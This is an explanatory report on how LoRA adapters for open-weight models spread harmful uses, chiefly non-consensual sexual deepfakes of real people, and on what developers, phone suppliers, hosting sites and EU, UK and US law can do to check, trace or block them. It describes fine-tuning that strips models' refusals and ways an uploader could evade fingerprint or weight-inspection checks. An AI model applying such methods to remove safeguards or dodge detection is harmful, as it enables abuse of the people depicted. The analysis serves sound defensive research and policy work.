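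A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor use, trace misuse to its source and give every user a fix, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. An improved version helps only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits on dangerous abilities before a release than for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

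OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, in the same way, because existing copies would keep working.

Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of the largest open-weight models to come from well-resourced groups, because these models need powerful hardware. Hardware is much less of an obstacle for phone-sized models, which people can already fine-tune on a phone.

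Refusals are not necessarily stronger in a locked base model, one whose supplier controls the software that runs it. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers weakened the safety training of OpenAI's closed models through the company's own fine-tuning service. But a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data, filter the answers and close accounts.

Apple's phone model and Gemini Nano are locked in a similar way, although they run on the user's device. On Apple's OS 26, a developer's harmful adapter could weaken the model's refusals, but Apple's guardrails stayed on.

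This protection covers only the built-in model. Someone could strip the safeguards from Gemma 4 E4B, the open-weight model behind the larger Gemini Nano 4, and ship the result in an app with no filter.

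## Do smaller files help harmful adapters spread?

The best-documented harmful adapters are made for generating images, not text. Each one adapts an open-weight image generator to depict a particular real person, so anyone with the file can generate new pictures of that person. Some people use these adapters to make sexual images of women without their consent.

Harmful adapters are small and have spread widely, but that doesn't prove their size is the reason. They are also cheap to train and in demand, and people share full-sized altered models too.

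### Almost 35,000 models of real people

Civitai is a large site where people share image models and adapters, and uploaders label their files with tags. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found in *Deepfakes on Demand* that models tagged "Celebrity" were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of an identifiable person. They collected all 34,439 models with that tag. These had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022, and 80% were also tagged "LoRA".

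Downloads don't measure abuse directly. One person may download dozens of files, and a single file can produce any number of pictures. Hawkins and colleagues also counted every model of an identifiable person as a deepfake model, whether or not its purpose was sexual. Only 46 of the models had the tag "nsfw" (not safe for work), although 14.5% had the tag "sexy". Civitai did not allow sexual images of real people on its pages, so uploaders had good reason not to advertise that use. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not generate images to test what the models could do.

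Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Most of the women were actors or musicians, but 14 were adult performers and 13 were internet personalities. Some people further down the list were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Making such a model takes little data or time. Hawkins and colleagues collected descriptions and tutorials in which people reported training an adapter on as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes, on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Such cards are expensive, but consumers can buy them. A few enthusiasts made a large share of the models. One account had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

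### A few large models and many small adapters

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) covers all of Civitai, not just one tag. By January 2025 the site offered 231,252 models, of which 221,304 were adapters and 9,948 were checkpoints, complete models that can generate images on their own. Civitai had flagged 33,804 of the adapters as imitating a real person, which is close to the Oxford count. Wagner and Cetinic then combined adapters of the same person and dropped doubtful cases, which left 16,078 names.

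The most downloaded file of any kind was a full-sized checkpoint for realistic images, with over 1.5 million downloads. The average celebrity model in the Oxford data had about 430. The checkpoint's size evidently did not deter people who wanted what it could do.

The popular checkpoints also supplied much of the sexual content. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most downloaded ones with only the word "woman" or "man". The women in the pictures were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Someone who had one of these checkpoints needed an adapter only for the face.

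Small files plausibly matter most in letting a user download one large model and then add any number of faces to it. Without adapters, depicting each of the 16,078 people would have required a separate complete model, and few users would have stored more than a handful.

Civitai users could also pay others to make what they wanted, through requests called bounties. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 62% were for a LoRA adapter and 30% for finished images. The researchers identified 323 bounties for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and classed 24 of the 323 as openly sexual. The 62% covers all bounties, so the share for LoRAs may have been different among those depicting real people.

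Ghosh and colleagues point out that a LoRA file, unlike a finished picture, is a reusable tool that can circulate long after the original request. That explains why someone would pay for an adapter instead of an image, but reusability doesn't depend on size, since a full-sized model is just as reusable. The prices are better evidence of what an adapter costs to make. Bounties paid $5 to $6 on average, although some requesters seem to have paid extra outside the system.

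### What happened after Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove models of real people. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, from the technology news site 404 Media, Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai had already stopped users from earning money from such content and made it harder to find. The reasons reported for the ban did not include the cost of storing the files.

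Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing the models, and users organised to save the files. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models, according to data from Wagner and Cetinic, and that volunteers had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. The volunteers gave the copies generic names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could look up what each file was. Some also shared software for uploading files in batches.

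Small files must have made this easier. If each adapter took up 35 MB, like the rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-1.7B, 5,000 of them would take up 175 GB, which fits on a laptop. As merged models of 3.45 GB each, they would take up about 17 TB, and copying them before a deadline would need a much faster connection. This is only an illustration, since image adapters vary in size, but it suggests that file size matters more to a few volunteers saving thousands of files than to a person downloading one.

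Other files went to 4chan, an anonymous message board. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 282,154 posts made from June to November 2025 in a long-running 4chan thread about sexual images of real people. Guides that users kept reposting there linked to 156 LoRA files depicting 141 women and no men. The links were torrents, which let users copy a file directly from one another, so no company has to host it.

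Posters mentioned LoRA files more than any other resource, in 13,834 posts, but 10,009 posts mentioned full-sized models. Posters mentioned a single checkpoint altered to produce nude images 1,049 times.

Mentions of these resources rose briefly in July and August. Medeiros and colleagues suggest "possible displacement" from Civitai, and one poster complained that the group had to make new private adapters because of the ban. But the evidence for displacement is thin. The data begin on 9 June, after the announcement, so there is no earlier level to compare with, and the rise came about two months after the ban. Medeiros and colleagues also cite *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) for the finding that new rules merely moved users to other platforms.

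There is better evidence that the files survived. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a different part of 4chan from January to March 2026. They found working links to 1,451 models that their publishers described as sexual, including 864 LoRA adapters of particular people. Nearly all the links led to a single archive. The original hosts had deleted 63% of the archived models at least once, but people could still download them.

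Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published, because deletion comes too late. Their 63% figure combines LoRA files with other fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether small files survived more often than large ones.

Adapters that survived the ban did not necessarily keep spreading. Before the ban, anyone could search for a celebrity's name on a site that had 12 to 13 million visitors a month in late 2024. Afterwards, they had to know about an archive or a forum thread. That probably stopped many casual users, but none of these studies compares downloads before and after the ban.

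### Tools that need no download

Many people who want such images never handle an adapter. Hugging Face hosts small web apps called Spaces, which run a model on a server and show the result in the browser. In July 2026 the watchdog group AI Forensics published *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation of Spaces (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026).

Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. They then tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied.

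To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which did not advertise sexual use. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In one week they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

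The requests show strong demand for tools that require no download, graphics card or training, but they cover only one week and a few test apps, so they do not represent all use of Hugging Face. A model classified the requests, and the researchers checked only some of its decisions. They also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognisable person. Adapters, by contrast, mostly depict celebrities, because training one takes a collection of photographs. Cui and colleagues estimated that 56% of the 24,105 sexual fakes they identified on 4chan showed people who were not celebrities. They attribute this partly to newer software that can undress or animate a person from a single picture.

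The models used to make the images fit that explanation. SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model with many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36% of the fully generated images of celebrities but 18% of the fully generated images of other people. The leading video model was Wan, which can generate a video from one photograph. It accounted for 61% of the videos of celebrities and 71% of the videos of other people. These figures rely on automatic detectors, and the software that identified celebrities was right on 88 of 100 test images, so small differences are weak evidence.

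File size makes no difference to someone who uses a hosted tool, but it can matter to whoever runs it. To personalise text models for ordinary users, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues served 512 adapters for an 8-billion-weight language model from one data-centre chip. They kept one copy of the base model and moved adapters in and out of the chip's memory. The operator of a site with many specialised image tools could save money in the same way, but Bouchaud and Semenzin did not report how many of the Spaces ran adapters.

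### How much does size add?

A small file is easier to store, copy and repost than a full model, but LoRA also makes training easier. 80% of the celebrity models were LoRA files, which could reflect easy training as much as easy sharing. One 4chan poster in Medeiros and colleagues' data said he had followed a guide to make adapters of women he knew. He could make the images himself without sending anyone a file.

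The quality of the base model also affected uploads. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Flux, a new open-weight image model, came out. By December, users were uploading almost 2,400 a month. LoRA files were already small before Flux, so file size cannot explain the timing. Hawkins and colleagues think Flux attracted these users because it produced better images and was easy to adapt.

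Hosting also affects how harmful adapters spread. Hawkins and colleagues used the names and descriptions of 15,349 models based on Stable Diffusion or Flux to judge which ones depicted real people.

| Base model | Models of real people on Hugging Face | Models of real people on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

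Among models built on the same family of base models, deepfake models were much more common on Civitai than on Hugging Face. The samples are not fully comparable, because the Civitai one contains only LoRA files and the researchers used different download thresholds for the two sites. But differences in the sites' rules and users probably explain much of the gap. At that time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people from its pages but not the models that could make them. Hawkins and colleagues read Hugging Face's policy as requiring the consent of anyone depicted, although 404 Media later found no explicit ban on models of real people there.

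Small files did not prevent Civitai from enforcing rules it took seriously, though it enforced some rules much better than others. It prohibited realistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. In August 2024 it also banned bounties for images of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

Researchers who develop smaller adapters can argue that the risk lies in the base model and how people deploy it. Fujisawa and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend combining their compression method with the base model's guardrails. Compression adds no ability to an adapter, and an adapter does nothing without a base model. Whoever runs them together also decides whether to filter the output.

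An adapter can supply what the base model's developer left out, which weakens this argument. Wan's developers reported removing inappropriate material from its training data, but Cui and colleagues note that people can still fine-tune it to produce sexual content. Stable Diffusion readily generates sexual images but is poor at depicting a particular named person, and an adapter corrects that. In text models, an adapter can remove refusals. Guardrails in an open-weight base model therefore offer little protection against someone who tries to defeat them.

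This reply is convincing about adapters in general, but it doesn't show that making them even smaller adds much danger. Gordon and colleagues reduced a 54 MB adapter to 8.6 MB, which saves a few seconds per download. Ordinary LoRA files had already reached a very large audience, so file size was probably not one of the remaining obstacles.

An adapter of a few dozen bytes could spread without a file host, because someone could paste it into a message. But the tiny adapters that Morris and colleagues trained improved a skill the base model already had. Teaching the model a face it has never seen would almost certainly take a larger adapter.

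Small files probably help most when a community wants thousands of separate variants and needs to share them quickly. They help much less when one altered model satisfies everyone, because people are willing to download a popular checkpoint of several gigabytes once.

### Evidence that would isolate the effect of size

The clearest test would offer the same behaviour as both an adapter and a merged model, on the same site at the same time, and compare how often people downloaded and reposted each. The experiment should use a harmless behaviour, such as a drawing style, and never a harmful model. It would need to separate people who already had the base model from people who didn't, since only the first group would have less to download if they chose the adapter.

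Compression is another way to separate the effect of file size from that of training cost. Gordon and colleagues' 54 MB and 8.6 MB versions cost the same to train and behave almost alike. If users shared the smaller version no more than the larger one, making files of about that size even smaller would be unlikely to affect how much they spread.

Wagner and Cetinic's list of the models that Civitai deleted could also help. It includes a digital fingerprint for each file. If researchers could recover the file sizes, they could check whether smaller files were more likely to reappear elsewhere. They would have to compare files with similar numbers of downloads, because volunteers may have saved the most popular ones first. They would also have to compare adapters of similarly famous people and account for the base model each adapter required.

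Even a clear result on reposting would not establish how much abuse the extra copies cause. If users who cannot find an adapter turn to a website that needs only one photograph, the number of abusive images may hardly change. Measuring the effect would require data on the images themselves, such as the share made with adapters before and after a large removal. Cui and colleagues' analysis of source models is a start, but it covers only 41 days.

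### Do the findings apply to text models?

Some of the factors that help harmful image adapters spread probably apply to text adapters too. People can copy both kinds easily, and a host that deletes an adapter cannot recall the copies. Both kinds also take little compute to train, and someone who can make an adapter at home doesn't need to find one.

The need for thousands of files is less likely to carry over to text models. An image adapter usually depicts one person, so each new target needs another file. An adapter that removes a text model's refusals, like the one Lermen and colleagues made for Llama 2, works for hundreds of requests. One file per base model could be enough, and sharing it as a merged model would be only modestly inconvenient.

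The closest text equivalent of a face adapter would be an adapter that imitates a particular person's writing. An impersonator could in principle train one on someone else's public posts, using the same methods that personalise a phone's model for its owner, and might want a separate file for each victim. But for many purposes a few writing samples in a prompt might be enough, much as many image tools now need only one photograph.

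Harm from text is also harder to count than harm from images. A file named after an actress shows its purpose, and researchers can often recognise a fake nude image when they find one. A harassing message gives little sign of whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. The lack of similar studies of text adapters is therefore weak evidence that harmful ones are rare.

Apple no longer lets outside developers attach adapters to the built-in models on its phones, and Google seems to have stopped too. A harmful adapter would therefore normally have to come with an app that supplies its own open-weight model. Someone who has to download that base model first doesn't download any less by using an adapter until they want a second one.

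## Who can check or block an adapter?

The maker of the base model, the supplier of the phone's operating system, the site that hosts the adapter file, and lawmakers can each stop some harmful adapters. But none of them can reliably stop someone who trains an adapter at home for an open-weight model, runs it on their own device and never uploads it.

### The maker of the base model

A company that runs its model on its own servers sees each request and decides which adapters to load. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so nearly all its influence comes before release. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data and test how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards, but no published method makes the weights reliably resistant to tampering.

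Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten popular open-weight language models from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, a staged release or a way to trace copies. Developers may use safeguards that they don't report.

A developer could keep some control by releasing only part of a model. In a split deployment, the phone runs some layers and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer could cut off people who misuse the model. But the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows replies, and the phone can no longer answer on its own, which removes much of the reason for putting the model there. Casper and colleagues also consider encrypting a model so that it accepts only inputs its developer has encrypted. Current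 methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but phone models have billions.

### Locked phones and open models

On a locked system, the phone loads an adapter into its built-in model only if the supplier has approved it. The supplier can require developers to submit each file, which it then tests and digitally signs. If an adapter is later found to be harmful, the supplier can withdraw the signature, and phones that check it will stop loading the file. Apple's programme for outside developers, which ended with OS 27, was looser because its entitlement approved the developer rather than each adapter, and its signature showed only which base model an adapter fitted.

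When a device runs an open-weight model, the app's developer or the device's owner chooses the weights. The operating system may detect only that an app is opening a data file.

| | Locked system | Device running an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the adapter | The system's supplier | The app's developer or the owner |
| What the supplier can inspect | Every adapter, if it requires developers to submit them | The app, and any files that come with it |
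| External filter | The supplier can keep it on | The app's developer or the owner decides |
| After someone finds an adapter harmful | Phones can stop loading it | Existing copies keep working |

The lock protects only the built-in model, so the supplier has to rely on its app store to catch apps that bring their own model and a harmful adapter. Store review misses some harmful apps. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found over 100 "nudification" apps in Apple's and Google's stores. These apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. If such an app runs its model on a server, the phone's operating system never handles the adapter.

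Much of the burden of locking falls on independent developers. The golf-coaching app's developers, for example, had to ship a merged model more than 400 times the size of their adapter. Users face longer downloads and have less free space on their phones. If the developer decides the model is too big to ship and uses a server instead, users also lose the privacy of a local answer. Nor can they attach a personal adapter trained in one app to the phone's own assistant.

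Locking also leaves the supplier to judge its own adapters. Adapters trained for ordinary tasks can weaken a model's refusals, and on a locked phone outside researchers can check for this only by sending prompts and reading the answers. With an open-weight model, they can also examine the weights.

### What a hosting site can check

A hosting site has the file, its description and the uploader's account before anyone downloads the adapter, and it can reject the upload or delete it later. Knowing which files to reject is difficult. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find the models that break their rules.

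The easiest check is to read the configuration file, which names the adapter's base model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) passed an adapter if this name exactly matched the intended model and the total size of the adapter's correction was more than 1. They calculated the size by squaring every entry of BA in every layer, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

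They searched Hugging Face for adapters for two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, and drew 40 at random for each. Only 6 of the 80 passed. Most of the failures were mismatches between adapter and model, so this result is weak evidence of how many public adapters are harmful. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 listed a different base model, and many of those probably worked well on the model they listed. Almost all the Mistral adapters were for version 0.1 or 0.2. Another 11 had almost no effect on the model.

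An adapter made for one base model can still do damage when merged into another. One adapter's page listed it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues merged it into Llama 3.1 with four sound adapters, accuracy on school maths problems was 38.1%, compared with 61.5% for the four alone. A test on ten short prompts had found nothing unusual about the adapter, so the configuration file was the only warning. But the uploader writes that file, and a dishonest uploader could name any model in it.

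Neither check tests for harm, and Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter made to remove safeguards could pass both. Adapters that pass a check individually may also behave differently when combined.

A site can also compare uploads with digital fingerprints of files it has already removed. An ordinary fingerprint identifies one exact file, which makes it easy to evade. As Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, point out, many different pairs of matrices have the same product. If R is any invertible matrix with r rows and r columns, then

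(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

An uploader can therefore change almost every number in the file without changing what the adapter does. The site could compare the products BA instead, but a little further training would change those too.

A site can act only on its own copies of an adapter. After Civitai's removals, people shared adapters through torrents and archives. In one 4chan post in Medeiros and colleagues' data, a user wrote that a well-known maker of adapters used only torrents because he was American.

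### Reading an adapter's weights

A site could test each adapter by attaching it to its base model and sending it harmful requests. That takes computing power, and the result depends on the choice of requests. The site can also inspect the adapter's weights for signs of harmful training at upload, without generating any text.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tried this with 38 adapters that he made for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a phone-sized model. For each adapted matrix, the method works as follows:

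1. Software multiplies B by A to get the correction, then splits the correction into separate directions, each with a strength.
2. It records how large the correction is and how evenly the strengths spread over the directions.
3. It measures the angle between the adapter's strongest directions and those of an average harmless adapter.
4. A simple classifier combines these measurements from all the layers into one score.

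The angles mattered most for identifying harmful adapters. Size alone was a poor guide because an adapter's correction grows with longer training, whatever its purpose. In a pilot study, a harmful adapter's summary measurements came within 4% of the harmless average after 600 training steps, when its behaviour differed most.

The ten harmless adapters learned to imitate good answers. Most of the others learned from pairs of answers that human raters had compared, but with the raters' preferences reversed. Eight of these learned to prefer the more harmful answer in each pair, and six learned to prefer the less helpful one. The classifier separated the harmless adapters from the altered ones without error.

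Paul then gave the adapted models 330 harmful requests. Models with harmless adapters complied with 11.2% of them on average, and models trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6%. Across 24 adapters, the correlation between the classifier's score and compliance was 0.72, which mostly reflects the difference between the two groups. Nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so they were little help in judging how harmful a particular adapter was. The classifier also flagged the adapters trained to be unhelpful, although models with those adapters complied with only 15.3% of the requests.

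The study is very small. The error-free test covered 11 adapters, and a classifier with a true error rate of over 20% could get all 11 right by luck. The harmless adapters also all came from one training method and the preference-trained ones from another, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise the method. The classifier also perfectly separated the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones. Training method can't explain that result, since both kinds were trained the same way, but the test included only five adapters.

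A classifier that had learned from preference-trained adapters failed completely on ten that Paul built without training, by writing directions from the model's internal activity straight into A and B. It rated all ten as healthier than any of the preference-trained adapters. The ten made the model produce gibberish, so they were not a realistic attack, but an uploader who knows which method a site's classifier recognises could choose another. Paul inspected only the query and value matrices, and he notes that one common way of removing refusals changes other matrices.

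A company that receives a personal adapter for checking can also use it to test guesses about the owner's records. Weight inspection may reduce this privacy risk. It needs no prompts and little computation, so a phone could plausibly run it and report only the score. Nobody has shown that weight inspection works on adapters trained from one person's data.

### Tracing who made an adapter

A hosting site can link an adapter to an account, and a locked phone system can link one to a registered developer. These links are lost once someone reposts the file elsewhere. Over 95% of the 4chan posts that Medeiros and colleagues collected were anonymous.

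The file itself offers some clues to its origin. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which developers hide in a model's weights or behaviour, and methods that infer from the weights which model descends from which. Quantisation, further fine-tuning, merging or pruning can make current watermarks undetectable. The methods for tracing descent can't yet handle models with several parents, and mapping a site as large as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. Both techniques can show where a model came from, but not who changed it.

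Yao and colleagues tried to recognise an adapter without having the file. They send the same inputs to an online service and to a local copy of its base model, then subtract one set of outputs from the other:

difference = service's output − base model's output

What remains reflects the adapter. On five services kept out of its development, the method could tell whether two sets of outputs came from the same adapter or from separately trained ones, with an AUC of 0.940. At a threshold that caught 95% of true matches, it also wrongly matched 10% of different pairs. An investigator who compared one adapter with 1,000 unrelated services would get about 100 false matches, so a match could suggest where to look but would not prove that a service uses the same adapter.

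The method also needs the exact base model and detailed outputs, such as the probability of each answer. It did little better than chance when a service returned only its final answers or free-form text, which is all that most chat apps show. It therefore suits a company or regulator with special access better than a victim who has found an abusive message.

### When does EU law treat a modifier as a provider?

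The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A model with a billion weights and a large training set typically reaches that level, which means many models that run on phones qualify.

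Someone who fine-tunes such a model becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If they don't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for most models is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

A rough rule for the compute that training takes is

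compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

LoRA needs somewhat less compute than full fine-tuning because it doesn't update the base model. Chen and colleagues' 38-minute run on a phone used a model with 4 billion weights and about 93,000 tokens. That comes to 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, 15 million times below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks on their filtered models used about 300 million tokens, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is still 2,700 times below it. Someone would have to train an adapter for the 4-billion-weight model on about 1.4 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

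The threshold is based on how much training someone did, which is a poor guide to danger because removing a model's refusals can take very little training. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the one-third rule as a presumption, and says that whether a change is significant depends on the case, including any change in systemic risk. A regulator might therefore argue that removing refusals is a significant change even below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

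Most adapter makers would not have to test for harm even if they became providers. The basic duties cover documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and someone who modifies a model has to document only the modification. Duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk only when training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than a typical phone model needs.

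### Laws on sexual fakes and the tools that make them

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) addresses sexual fakes more directly. It amends the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people who have not consented. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

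A provider breaks the rule by offering a system intended for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The amending law's introduction lists examples of safeguards: cleaned training data, refusal training, filters and a way to report misuse. Deployers, the people or organisations that use a system, break the rule if they use it to make such material, even if the system itself is lawful.

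It is unclear how far this applies to adapters. A briefing on the agreed text, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), states that the foreseeable result must be reproducible "without significant technical modification". If attaching a ready-made adapter counts as a significant modification, the maker of an open-weight image model is not responsible for what the adapter adds. Otherwise, the maker has to anticipate adapters that people already share widely. The Commission's guidelines on banned practices do not resolve this, because they date from February 2025 and, as the central bank Latvijas Banka notes, do not cover the new bans.

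The ban also applies to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from models. A model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, and an adapter file is less than a complete model. Someone who puts an adapter into a working nudification app clearly offers a system, but someone who uploads only the file may not. Many image adapters supply only a person's face and rely on a popular checkpoint for the nudity, so neither file makes a nude fake of that person by itself. A site that only hosts the file is even less likely to count as the provider of a system.

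Private users may fall outside the ban, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law would then have to cover a hobbyist who makes fakes at home.

US law focuses on the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated images. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required sites that host users' content to let victims request removal. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that the Act covers people who share the images and the platforms that host them, but not people who make the tools, teach others to use them or request fakes. On that reading, posting a link to an adapter without an image is not an offence under the Act.

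Medeiros and colleagues describe UK law as broader because it also criminalises generating such images, but they say it does not deter people who distribute the tools. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced by the UK government in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to make child sexual abuse images. Its definition of an image generator included electronic information as well as programs, so it would cover an adapter file made to produce such images. In December 2025 the government announced plans to ban nudification tools too.

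| Rule | Adapter file | Host of the file | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for providers of general-purpose models | Only if training it took enough compute | No | No |
| EU ban on systems that make sexual fakes | Unclear for a file alone, yes as part of a working system | Unclear if it only stores the file | Professional users who make the images |
| UK bill of 2025 on generators of child abuse images | Yes, if someone made it for that purpose | Possibly, as a supplier | Separate offences cover the images |
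| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | No | Only for images it carries | People who publish the images |

A rule that covers adapter files can still be hard to enforce against the people who share them. Some of the 4chan users in Medeiros and colleagues' study said they had moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, because they believed the US law didn't apply there. Others posted from countries with weaker rules. Medeiros and colleagues therefore recommend extending liability to people who distribute tools and aligning the rules between countries. They also warn that overly broad laws could cause harm. People use the same LoRA software to make abusive and ordinary adapters, so a law against adapters in general would affect far more harmless developers than abusers.
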